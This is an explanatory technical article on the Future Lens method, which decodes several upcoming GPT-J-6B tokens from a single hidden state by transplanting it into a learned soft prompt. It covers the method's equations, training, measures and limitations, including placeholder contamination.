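# Decoding future tokens by transplanting a hidden state into a learned soft prompt

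## Hidden states, soft prompts and the measures of a correct reading

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token it computes many vectors, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information those vectors carry. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes a technique, also called Future Lens, for trying to recover several of the model's upcoming tokens from a single vector, which belongs to one token at one stage of the computation. The paper tests the technique on GPT-J-6B, an openly available model from 2021. The best-performing version copies the vector into a second run of the same model, behind a short trained input called a soft prompt.

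### From tokens to hidden states

GPT-J-6B is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama. A model of this kind assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying one conditional probability per token:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

At every position, then, the model's output is a probability distribution over the next token, given everything up to that point.

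The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives one starting vector per position, and these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, which applies a non-linear function to each position separately (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Both blocks add their output to the vector already at the position. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, and $h_T^l$ denotes the hidden state at position $T$ after layer $l$.

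Attention is the only place where positions interact. An attention block consists of several heads, and at position $i$ in layer $l$ a single head computes

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,h_j^{\,l-1}\,W_V W_O$$

The weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to one over $j$. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$. The weights set how much the head takes from each position, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and how it writes the result.

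The sum stops at $j=i$, so a position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. This is called causal attention. A token's hidden states therefore stay the same however the text continues. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones through the hidden states of the layer below. In layer 10, for example, a position uses the layer-9 hidden states of earlier positions. Because no layer follows the last one, later positions can't use its hidden states, which serve only to predict the next token.

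To make that prediction, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position, rescales it (a step called layer normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The product is one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The model generates text by repeating this procedure. Pal and colleagues write $y_T$ for the distribution that the model computes at position $T$. They use greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most probable token, $x_{T+1}=\arg\max y_T$. The model appends this token to the text, computes $y_{T+1}$ from the longer text, and so on. Greedy generation involves no chance, so a given opening has exactly one continuation, which is the correct answer for a decoder that predicts future tokens.

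GPT-J 6B (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021) has 28 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, and an embedding matrix of 50,400 entries, of which the tokenizer uses only 50,257. For a six-token input, the 28 layers produce 168 hidden states. The model has about six billion trained parameters and learned to predict the next token on the Pile, a large collection of English text. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, and further experiments would be needed to find out whether the results on it also hold for later models.

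### Does the vector at "in" already hold "York"?

Pal and colleagues use the running example "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the last layer's hidden state at "in", so that state must encode "New". It need not encode "York", because the model predicts "York" one step later, at the position of "New", where it can attend to "Madison Square Garden" and work out the city again. But some hidden state at "in" may already encode "York" and "City" along with "New", for instance because the layers below it have retrieved the city's name as a unit. Pal and colleagues test whether this happens.

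The offset $N$ is the distance to a future token, counted from zero at the immediate next token. "New" is at $N=0$, "York" at $N=1$ and "City" at $N=2$. At offset $N$, a decoder tries to reproduce $y_{T+N}$, the distribution that the model computes after reading $N$ tokens of its own output. This numbering can be confusing, because "York" is at $N=1$ but lies two places after "in". The model is trained directly to predict the token at $N=0$, so only offsets of 1 and above are interesting as predictions of the future.

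On one reading of the question, the answer is yes almost by default. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer with random initial weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different texts lead to the same final hidden state at the last token is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. If the vector at "in" comes from only one text, and greedy generation gives that text only one continuation, then the vector determines "York" and every token after it.

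This doesn't show that "York" can be read directly from the vector. Anyone who used the vector in that way would first have to recover the text and then run the model on it, and that run would produce "York". Recovering the text is also hard. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues supply tests candidate tokens one position at a time, using the hidden states at all positions of a layer; they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. (The proof also assumes smooth components, and coarse rounding of the numbers can make different texts produce the same vector.) The vector determines "York", but it is still unclear how directly a decoder can extract it, and with how much help. A decoder that does a lot of its own computing can succeed when "York" is only implicit in the vector, so its success is weaker evidence about the vector than the success of a very simple decoder.

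### Readouts of the next token

Researchers had built decoders for intermediate hidden states before 2023, but for $N=0$ only. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes a hidden state from some middle layer and treats it as if it were the last, applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ at once:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l)=\text{LayerNorm}[h^l]\,W_U$$

This effectively assumes that the remaining layers would have added nothing. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on several other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top answer in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a prediction of the next one. Part of the trouble is that different layers encode the same information differently. Their tuned lens adds a trained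 correction for each layer, so that the unembedding matrix receives $A_l h^l+b_l$ instead of $h^l$. They trained the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to make the result match the model's own final distribution at the same position. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) similarly used linear regression to fit a matrix from the hidden states of one layer to those of a later layer, again at the same position. Applied at "in", all of these methods are meant to predict "New". Pal and colleagues extended the idea to later positions with their own linear decoders, which they compared with the soft prompt.

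### Text prompts and soft prompts

A text prompt steers a model through words placed before the input. For example, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) notes that putting "Barack" in front makes the model give "Obama" a much higher probability. Finding a good text prompt for a more complex task is hard because the candidates are sequences of vocabulary entries, so one can swap words but can't adjust a word slightly in a helpful direction.

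Soft prompts remove that restriction. A text prompt reaches the model's layers as a list of vectors from the embedding matrix, so one can skip the words and supply vectors directly. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, place $p$ trainable vectors in front of the embedded input. They run the model, compare its output with the desired output, and propagate the error back through all the layers to the prompt. They then adjust only the prompt's numbers and keep the model frozen, meaning that its own weights don't change. For the largest model they used, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers.

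A handful of vectors can have a large effect because causal attention lets every later position attend to the prompt's positions in every layer. A change at the input can therefore affect higher layers and later positions. Li and Liang point out that such vectors are strictly more expressive than words, because they can take the value of any real word's embedding or any value in between. Their method trains vectors for every layer, while Lester and colleagues train only the input vectors.

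The drawback of soft prompts is that people can't read them as text. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained vectors, they found tight clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made little sense as sequences. They also found the names of the possible answers among the nearest neighbours, and took this as a sign that training had stored the expected outputs in the prompt. This complicates the use of a soft prompt to read a hidden state, because the trained prompt can contribute information of its own, and a correct reading may come partly from that information.

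### Scoring a reading

All the measures that follow compare a decoder's predictions with the original model's, not with the facts. If GPT-J-6B had placed Madison Square Garden in New Jersey, a decoder that read "Jersey" from the hidden state would count as correct.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the measures work. Suppose that after "Madison Square Garden is located in New" the original model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Two decoders predict the token at $N=1$ from the hidden state at "in". Decoder A gives "York" 0.6 and "Jersey" 0.3, while Decoder B gives "York" 0.3 and "Jersey" 0.6. Both assign the remaining 0.1 to other tokens.

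Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is the average over tokens, weighted by $p$, of the logarithm of $p/q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $q$ gives very little probability to a token that $p$ makes likely. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value. With the original model as $p$ and all the other tokens grouped as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.29 for decoder A and 0.90 for decoder B. KL divergence serves mainly as a training target. Belrose and colleagues minimize it to fit the tuned lens, and Pal and colleagues to fit the soft prompt.

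Pal and colleagues report their results with two simpler measures from Yom Din and colleagues. Precision@1 is the share of cases in which the decoder's top token is also the original model's top token. More generally, Precision@k is the share in which the decoder's top token is among the original model's $k$ most probable tokens. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the decoder's top token, so lower is better. It is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$ for decoder A and $-\ln 0.02\approx 3.912$ for decoder B.

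| Invented example | Top token | KL divergence | Precision@1 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | "York" | 0.29 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Decoder B | "Jersey" | 0.90 | 0 | 3.912 |

Surprisal distinguishes near misses from wildly wrong answers, which Precision@1 does not. A third decoder that answered with a token that the original model gives a one-in-a-million probability would also score 0 on Precision@1, but its surprisal would be about 13.8. However, the lowest possible surprisal depends on the text. Where the original model's most likely token has a probability of only 0.3, even a perfect decoder cannot get below 1.20, so an average over many texts partly reflects how predictable those texts were. Neither measure depends on the decoder's confidence, so decoder A would score the same if it had given "York" a probability of 0.99.

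A correct answer also doesn't show what information the decoder used. "York" is a common word after "New", so a decoder given only the token "New" would often predict it.

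## Transplanting one hidden state into another prompt

If the vector at "in" encodes "New York City", putting it into a run on unrelated text should push the model towards "New York City" there too. Pal and colleagues test this by running GPT-J-6B twice with the same frozen weights. The source run processes the original text and supplies the hidden state. The target run processes a different text, the target prompt, and at one point the saved hidden state replaces the target run's own. This replacement is called a transplant, or patching.

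Patching was already a common interpretability tool, but Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patchscopes* that researchers had mostly used it to locate information. They replaced particular hidden states, usually with the same prompt in both runs, and observed which replacements changed a prediction. Future Lens uses the same operation to read a state's content, so the target prompt should be unrelated to the source text.

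### The procedure step by step

The source text in this example is again "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the target prompt is "Tell me something about", which Pal and colleagues use in their illustration. Counting each word as one token, the source text has length $T=6$ and the target prompt has length $M=4$. To read the hidden state after layer 14, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the source text and save $h_6^{14}$, the hidden state at "in" after layer 14. Let the model continue greedily and keep the tokens it produces: "New", "York", "City".
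2. Start the target run and compute layers 1 to 14 normally at all four positions.
3. Overwrite $h_4^{14}$, the hidden state at "about", with the saved vector. Leave the states at "Tell", "me" and "something" as they are.
4. Compute layers 15 to 28. At "about", these layers now work on a vector from another text, but their attention heads can only draw on the words of the target prompt.
5. Turn the final state at position 4 into a distribution over the next token. This is the reading for $N=0$, and it is correct if "New" comes out on top.
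6. Append "New" to the target prompt, keep the transplant at position 4, and take the distribution at position 5. This is the reading for $N=1$, which should give "York". Then append "York" and read position 6, which should give "City".

The procedure involves no training. It inserts the vector at the same layer it came from, so layer 15 receives input in the format that layer 14 normally produces.

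Pal and colleagues write the reading at $N=0$ as their equation 8:

$$\hat y_M=G(c\,\|\,h_M^l:=h_T^l)$$

Here $G$ is the whole model, from input tokens to the distribution at the last position, and $c=[c_1,\dots,c_M]$ is the target prompt. The double bar means "run with the following intervention" and is unrelated to the one in the KL divergence. The intervention replaces $h_M^l$, the target run's state at its last position after layer $l$, with $h_T^l$ from the source run. The hat marks a distribution from the target run. The reading succeeds to the extent that $\hat y_M$ resembles $y_T$, the source run's distribution at "in".

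Equation 9 covers the later tokens. With the subscripts adjusted as explained below, it is

$$y_{T+i}=G(x+[x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+i}])$$

$$\hat y_{M+i}=G(c+[x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+i}]\,\|\,h_M^l:=h_T^l)$$

The plus sign joins two sequences of tokens, $x$ is the source text, and $i$ is the offset of the token to predict. Both lines append the same tokens. The first gives the original model's distribution after them, and the second gives the target run's, with the transplant still in place at position $M$. In the paper, both lists run to $x_{T+N}$ for every $i$. Taken literally, this would give every offset the same distribution, because $G$ returns only the distribution at the last position. However, because attention is causal, a single target run with all the tokens appended contains the readings for every offset.

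The appended tokens always come from the source run, even where the target run predicted something else. This is called teacher forcing, and it keeps the two runs' predictions comparable. If the target run predicted "the" instead of "New" and then continued from its own prediction, its next prediction would concern a different text, and comparing it with "York" would make little sense. However, the appended tokens also give the target run some information about the source text that did not pass through the hidden state.

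### What a correct reading shows

Without the transplant, the target prompt yields the distribution $\hat y_M^*=G(c)$, in which "New York City" is an unlikely continuation of "Tell me something about". At $N=0$, the transplanted vector is the only part of the target run that depends on the source text. So if "New" is the top token with the transplant but not without it, the vector caused the change. Pal and colleagues conclude that in such a case the hidden state prominently encodes the information needed for the prediction.

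At $N=1$ the inference is less direct, because the target run's input also includes "New". "Tell me something about New" might well continue with "York" even without a transplant. Attributing the answer to the vector would require comparing it with $G(c+[x_{T+1}])$, the distribution for the same prompt and appended token with nothing transplanted.

The vector can be responsible for the output without containing the finished answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the transplant can add information of their own. If the state at "in" encoded only the arena's name and the fact that the sentence is about a location, the remaining layers of the target run could retrieve the city from the model's weights, and the output would still be "New York City". On their account, a successful transplant shows that the rest of the model can decode the information from the vector without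 going back to the source text, in this case the words "Madison Square Garden". It does not show that the vector stores "New York City" as such.

The transplant removes a lot of context. In Pal and colleagues' test set, an average of 535 tokens precede the token whose state they transplant. In the source run, the model can use the hidden states of all those tokens, in every layer, when it processes the next token. In the target run, it has only the transplanted vector and a prompt of about ten tokens.

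### Four fixed prompts

A fixed prompt is an ordinary text prompt with nothing trained. Pal and colleagues tested four of them:

- a polite request, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", which ends in an opening quotation mark
- an announcement of tokens, "The multi-tokens present here are", which also ends in an opening quotation mark
- an announcement of concepts, "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:", which ends in an opening bracket
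- a special end-of-text marker and then "This state is describing about the following concept:", which ends in the colon

In each prompt, the source state replaces the hidden state of this final punctuation mark, at the same layer the source state came from. The model would normally produce a phrase right after this position. The prompts' wording is generic enough to suit any source text and doesn't suggest a particular continuation.

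The words "this hidden state" in a prompt affect the output only as other words do, through the vectors they produce, which later positions attend to. They do not give the model access to its hidden states. Which wording helps has to be tested, and Pal and colleagues note that the intervention works better with some prompts than with others.

For this reason, a failed transplant is weak evidence about what the hidden state contains. Suppose the target run continues the prompt with "the" and shows no sign of New York. The state may lack the information, or it may contain it in a weaker form that this prompt doesn't bring out, a possibility Pal and colleagues raise. The prompt's own words favour certain continuations, and the vector has to outweigh their influence. Even if an experimenter tries four prompts and finds nothing, another prompt might still work.

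Ghandeharioun and colleagues provide some evidence that the surrounding text matters in this way. They decoded the immediate next token in LLaMA2 13B using a target prompt made of random tokens, each repeated after an arrow, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello". This pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever it finds at the last position. Five different random sets of tokens gave similar results. As a control, they put the same kind of state into a prompt with only one real token, preceded by padding so that the state kept its original position number. This was less effective overall. The source states contained the same information in both conditions, so the difference came from the prompt.

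The fixed prompts did much worse than the trained soft prompt in GPT-J-6B. On this reasoning, their low scores are a lower limit on how much information about future tokens the hidden states contain.

### Which layers can use the transplanted vector

A transplant can also fail for a reason that depends on the layer and follows from causal attention alone.

The appended "New" sits just to the right of the transplant. In layer $k$, an attention head at this position uses the hidden states that layer $k-1$ produced. The transplanted vector can reach the head from the prompt only through $h_M^{k-1}$, the state at the prompt's last position, $M$. Because the transplant overwrites the output of layer $l$, this state is the prompt's own when $k-1 < l$ and the transplanted vector when $k = l+1$. In higher layers, it is the transplanted vector plus the outputs that later blocks have added to it.

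Later positions can therefore use the transplanted vector only in the last $28-l$ layers, $l+1$ to 28. In layers 1 to $l$, they attend to the target prompt as if no transplant had happened.

| Transplant after layer | Later positions see the prompt's own state in | Later positions see the transplant's effect in | Number of layers with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 1 | layers 2–28 | 27 |
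| 7 | layers 1–7 | layers 8–28 | 21 |
| 14 | layers 1–14 | layers 15–28 | 14 |
| 21 | layers 1–21 | layers 22–28 | 7 |
| 27 | layers 1–27 | layer 28 | 1 |
| 28 | layers 1–28 | none | 0 |

For "City", at $N=2$, the position of "York" can also get information from the vector indirectly, by attending to the position of "New". That position can receive the information no earlier than layer $l+1$, so "York" can get it from there only in layer $l+2$ or above.

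The last row of the table is an extreme case. No layer follows layer 28, so at offsets of 1 and above, a transplant there has no effect at all:

$$\hat y_{M+i}=G(c+[x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+i}])\qquad\text{for } l=28,\ i\ge 1$$

Under these conditions, a decoder's correct predictions come from the prompt and the appended tokens. At $N=0$, by contrast, the prediction comes from position $M$ itself, and after layer 28 the model only normalizes the state and applies the unembedding matrix. Transplanting the source run's final state therefore reproduces the source run's distribution exactly, so $\hat y_M=y_T$ for any prompt. Consistent with this, Pal and colleagues report that accuracy at $N=0$ peaks at the last layer. For later tokens it peaks in the middle layers, and the layer count matters for interpreting that peak.

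These numbers assume the paper's notation, in which $h^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and the layers run from 1 to 28. If the experiments' code counted layers from zero, as is common, or overwrote a layer's input instead of its output, the counts could shift by one. That would hardly matter at layer 14, but at the top layer it would determine whether one layer or none can still use the vector.

### Placeholder contamination

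The transplant replaces the hidden state of a placeholder token. In the layers below the transplant, later positions take in the placeholder's original state instead of the transplanted vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the resulting interference placeholder contamination.

They noticed it when they used transplants to study how a model works out which person or thing a name refers to. Their target prompt listed three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended in the letter "x". They took the hidden state at the last token of another name, substituted it for the state at "x" in the same layer, and let the model write a description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom when the state came from layer 1 or 2, a royal title when it came from layer 4 or 5, and Diana herself when it came from layer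 6. Evidently the state at "Wales" takes in more of the preceding words from one layer to the next.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated this for the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset. They used states from the first ten layers and scored the generated descriptions by the word sequences they shared with Wikipedia's. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It is not obvious why a model that has identified Diana by layer 6 would lose that information soon afterwards. The researchers suggest that contamination could be the cause, because the words being generated have more layers in which to attend to the original "x" when the transplant happens in a later layer.

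The clearest example is "Paris Hilton". Over the first six layers, Vicuna 13B's descriptions went from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels to the socialite. From layer 7 on, the model described "x" as a placeholder or a variable. These later descriptions seem to have come from the prompt's own "x", because a state that had merely become harder to decode would more likely have produced vague or mistaken descriptions.

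The evidence about the decline in general is less conclusive. This experiment always used the same source and target layer, so the source state changed along with the number of layers exposed to "x". A second experiment varied the two layers separately. It used prompts such as "The largest city in x", with the state for "United States" in place of "x", and counted a success if the right answer appeared within 20 generated tokens. (The main text gives GPT-J-6B as the model, though a note on the statistics mentions a model with 40 layers.) Success was highest when both layers were early or in the middle. It was lower for late target layers, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues again attribute to the placeholder. But a late target layer also leaves fewer layers that can use the vector. Each layer in which later positions attend to "x" is one in which they don't attend to the transplanted state,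 so success rates alone cannot separate the two effects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave it to future work to measure contamination and test whether another placeholder would reduce it.

Future Lens is subject to the same problem because it also transplants a state into the layer that the state came from. With a fixed prompt and a transplant after layer 14, the position of "New" attends to an ordinary quotation mark, bracket or colon in its first 14 layers. This affects only readings at $N\ge 1$. At $N=0$ the prediction comes from the transplanted position itself, where no later computation uses the placeholder's lower-layer states.

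Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose two remedies for future study, transplanting at several token positions at once or in several layers at once. For example, overwriting the placeholder in layers 1 to 14 as well would prevent later positions from attending to the quotation mark's own states in those layers. But if the replacements were the source run's states from those layers, the reading would draw on 14 hidden states, and Future Lens is meant to test what a single one contains. Copying the layer-14 state into all the lower layers would use only one vector, but those layers don't normally receive vectors in that format.

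## Training the soft prompt

A fixed prompt can fail because of its wording, and nobody can test every wording. Pal and colleagues therefore replaced the words with trainable vectors. They used gradient descent to adjust these vectors so that the target run reproduces the source run's predictions as closely as possible. They call the result a learned prompt.

### The size of the prompt

The soft prompt consists of ten vectors, which is about the length of the fixed prompts. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, like the embedding of a real GPT-J-6B token, so one prompt has

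$$10\times 4{,}096=40{,}960$$

trainable numbers. Pal and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each of the 28 layers, which makes 1,146,880 numbers in total. The model's own six billion weights stay frozen.

In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Opening AI's Black Box*), Pal and her co-author David Bau said the team had tried a few other prompt lengths and saw no sign that length made a large difference, but had not studied the question in detail.

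The prompt is much smaller than the linear decoders that Pal and colleagues trained for comparison. A matrix that maps one hidden state to another has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, which is 410 times as many as the prompt. A matrix that maps a hidden state directly to the 50,400 vocabulary scores has about 206 million, or 5,040 times as many. Decoding with the prompt is still more complex, because it uses all the frozen layers above the transplant, while a linear decoder only multiplies the hidden state by one matrix.

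### One training step

Suppose the hidden state comes from layer 14 and the offset is $N=1$. In the source run, the model processes "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the hidden state at "in" after layer 14 is saved. The model's most probable next token is "New". With "New" appended to the source text, the model computes a next-token distribution in which "York" is the most probable token. This distribution is the training target.

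The input of the target run consists of the ten trainable vectors, which replace token embeddings at positions 1 to 10, and the ordinary embedding of "New" at position 11. After layer 14, the saved state from "in" overwrites the state at position 10. Layers 15 to 28 then run as usual, and the model computes a distribution at position 11. The loss measures how far this distribution is from the target.

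Pal and colleagues write the objective as their equation 10:

$$\operatorname{argmin}\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{M+N};\,y_{T+N})$$

Equation 11 defines the target run's distribution. With the offset written as $N$ throughout, it is

$$\hat y_{M+N}=G([c_1,\dots,c_M,x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}]\,\|\,h_M^l:=h_T^l)$$

This has the same form as the fixed-prompt version, except that $c_1,\dots,c_M$ are now trainable vectors and $M=10$. The minimization covers these vectors only. In pseudocode, training for $N=1$ looks like this:

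```
for each layer l from 1 to 28:
    C = ten vectors of 4,096 numbers        # the only trainable values
    for each training text x:
        h    = state at the last token of x after layer l
        x1   = model's top next token after x          # "New"
        y    = model's distribution after x + x1       # mostly "York"
        yhat = model's distribution after C + x1,
               with h overwriting position 10 after layer l
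        loss = KL divergence between yhat and y
        C    = C - step_size * gradient of loss with respect to C
```

Pal and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 10,000 text samples from the Pile. They used only positions where GPT-J-6B predicts the next token correctly, so the appended "New" is both the model's prediction and the next word in the original text. They do not report the vectors' starting values, the step size or the number of passes over the data.

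### Where the gradient flows

The gradient tells the training procedure how a small change in each trainable number would change the loss. Its calculation starts at the output and works backwards. If the divergence weights each token by the source run's probability, the derivative with respect to the score $z_v$ of a vocabulary entry $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial z_v}=\hat y_v-y_v$$

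For example, suppose the source run gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.02, while the half-trained prompt gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The derivative is −0.60 for "York" and +0.58 for "Jersey". To reduce the loss, the update should raise the score of "York" and lower that of "Jersey" by a similar amount.

The scores come from position 11, so the gradient passes down through the layers there, and at every attention block part of it also moves left to the positions that "New" attends to. It reaches the first nine prompt vectors both directly, because "New" can attend to positions 1 to 9 in all 28 layers, and through position 10. Above layer 14, position 10 contains the transplanted state, and its attention heads combine that state with information from the nine positions to its left. Training can therefore change how the upper layers process the transplanted state.

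The transplant overwrites the hidden state of the tenth vector, $c_{10}$, so no gradient reaches $c_{10}$ through that state. The vector is still trainable because, in layers 1 to 14, "New" attends to the earlier states at position 10, which depend on $c_{10}$. Training can therefore reduce the contamination from these lower-layer states, or even make them useful.

The source run's hidden state and distribution do not depend on the prompt, so they are constants during training and no gradient needs to flow into the source run. Training therefore cannot add "York" to the hidden state at "in", but the prompt can learn that "York" often follows "New", because the direct route from "New" to the prompt bypasses the transplanted state.

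### Two descriptions of the objective

Pal and colleagues describe the objective differently in their experimental setup, where they say training maximizes the probability of generating "the token from the prefix context at the penultimate layer". This description refers to a single token, whereas equation 10 compares whole distributions. It also mentions the penultimate layer, which does not appear in the equation.

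Taken literally, the phrase could mean that the token to be predicted comes from layer 27 of the source run, and this might differ from the token the model finally produces. It could also refer to the last hidden state, if the unembedding counts as the final layer. That reading would fit the rest of the paper better. The caption of the paper's diagram also mentions a KL criterion and gives "York" as the prediction to match, so KL divergence is the better-supported reading, but the paper's wording leaves it unclear what the experiments used.

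Equation 10 doesn't make clear which distribution provides the weights in the KL divergence, because it puts the target run's distribution first without defining the notation. By the usual mathematical convention, the first distribution provides the weights. But the KL function in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, takes the prediction first and weights by the second distribution, so the equation could be following the order used in the code.

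In the invented example, the three possible objectives give these derivatives:

| Objective | "York" | "Jersey" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the source run | −0.60 | +0.58 | +0.02 |
| KL divergence, weighted by the target run | −0.85 | +1.00 | −0.15 |
| Probability of "York" only (as negative logarithm) | −0.70 | +0.60 | +0.10 |

All three objectives favour "York" over "Jersey", and the choice between them probably matters little when the source run gives "York" such a high probability. It matters more when the source run's probabilities are close, such as 0.4 for "York" and 0.35 for "Jersey". Either KL objective would then train the target run to give similar probabilities, while the single-token objective would push "York" towards 1. Precision@1 and surprisal would not directly measure this overconfidence, but it would affect the shading of the Future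 Lens display, which depends on the target run's probabilities.

### The difference from prefix tuning

Pal and colleagues call their prompt a prefix and contrast its training with Li and Liang's prefix tuning. During training, Li and Liang use a small extra network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) to generate the prefix from a smaller set of trained numbers, then discard the network at the end. Pal and colleagues update the prompt vectors directly. They report that this gave significantly better prompts, but they publish no figures for the comparison.

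Pal and colleagues describe the difference from prefix tuning as sending the gradient through the model "instead of a temporary MLP". The gradient passes through the frozen model in both methods, but in prefix tuning it then continues into the MLP, so this wording could be misleading. Their prompt seems to consist only of input vectors, since they give its size as 10 by 4,096. In this respect the method is closer to the prompt tuning of Lester and colleagues.

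Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that the team tried to convert a successful prompt into real tokens and got gibberish, including some strings that only looked like words. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) describes this result as typical of soft prompts. Bau compares the prompt to a key that unlocks an ability the model already has. The prompt's size fits this view, since 40,960 trained values could hardly contain a new language model. But nobody can check Bau's view by reading the prompt, and a prompt of this size can still store some common word pairs.

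### Training for one offset and testing on others

The main results in the paper come from prompts trained for $N=1$ only. (Pal and colleagues sometimes call this "the next token", although that is $N=0$ in their numbering.) They used the same prompts to read tokens at $N=0$, 2 and 3. The appendix also covers training for each of the other offsets. In the running example, the four training tasks are:

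| Training offset | Appended tokens | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| $N=0$ | none | "New" |
| $N=1$ | "New" | "York" |
| $N=2$ | "New York" | "City" |
| $N=3$ | "New York City" | whatever the model generates next |

Soft prompts trained for $N=1$ worked best. Pal and colleagues found that they also worked surprisingly well at the other offsets, whereas prompts trained for other offsets did poorly at $N=1$.

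They don't explain this asymmetry, but the structure of the target run suggests two possible reasons. With $N=0$, the model makes its prediction at position 10, where the transplant has already overwritten everything that came from the tenth prompt vector. No other position that affects the prediction can attend to that vector. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero, and it keeps its starting values throughout training. In the later test at $N=1$, the appended token "New" attends to this untrained vector in the layers below the transplant. The prompt was also never trained with anything appended to it.

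Prompts trained for $N=2$ and $N=3$ do not have that problem, but the appended tokens reveal more of the answer. "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" whatever the hidden state contains, so training does less to make the prompt draw on the hidden state. Such a prompt could do worse at $N=1$, where only one token is appended. Both explanations are guesses, and Pal and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish them.

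*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. Its later version of FutureLens trains a map for each layer instead of a soft prompt. The map uses the hidden state at one token to predict the final state at the next token, and the model's unembedding turns this prediction into a distribution. As in equation 10, the training target is the distribution that the model itself computes at the later position, but the map has to make its prediction without help from the frozen layers. At the position where the model chooses the article, the word after the article was among the top five decoded tokens in around 90% of cases in the best late layers, much more often than in a control with random tokens. The top-five criterion is more lenient than Precision@1, and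 the model particularly needs information about the following word when it chooses an article.

### The Future Lens display

Pal and colleagues used the trained prompt to build a visualization, which gave the paper its name. It displays the user's text as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell shows the four tokens decoded from one hidden state, for $N=0$ to $N=3$. A text of five tokens produces 140 cells and 560 decoded tokens.

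The shade of a cell shows the model's average confidence in the decoded tokens, with darker meaning more confident. Averaging can hide a doubtful token. For example, if the four tokens had probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the average would be about 0.73, and the cell would be fairly dark despite the first token's low probability.

The paper's example is "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J-6B splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". Marty McFly is the hero of the film *Back to the Future*. The column for "from" includes these readings:

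| Layer | Four tokens decoded from the state at "from" |
|---|---|
| 5 | Oklahoma first time I |
| 7 | Australia movie. (line break) |
| 10 | Australia movie "The |
| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 23 | 1984 Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 27 | the movie "Back |
| 28 | Back future. (line break) |

The text decoded from the early layers mostly begins with a place, which is a sensible guess after "from" without knowing who Marty McFly is. Pal and colleagues say the association with a film begins around layer 6. In the printed grid, "movie" first appears in the seventh row and is missing from the eighth. Every row from 9 to 27 contains either "movie" or part of the title.

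As late as layer 13, the first decoded token is still "Boston", while the next three already refer to a film whose title begins with "Back". Decoding only the next token would show just "Boston". In cases like this, decoding several tokens gives a fuller picture of the hidden state.

In the "Mc" column, the first decoded token completes a common surname in the lower layers (McAfee, McLean or McBride) and changes to "Fly" at layer 19. In the "Fly" column, many middle layers produce "movie Marty McFly". This may be a prediction, or it may just repeat the name the model has already read, so a cell can reflect earlier text as well as later text.

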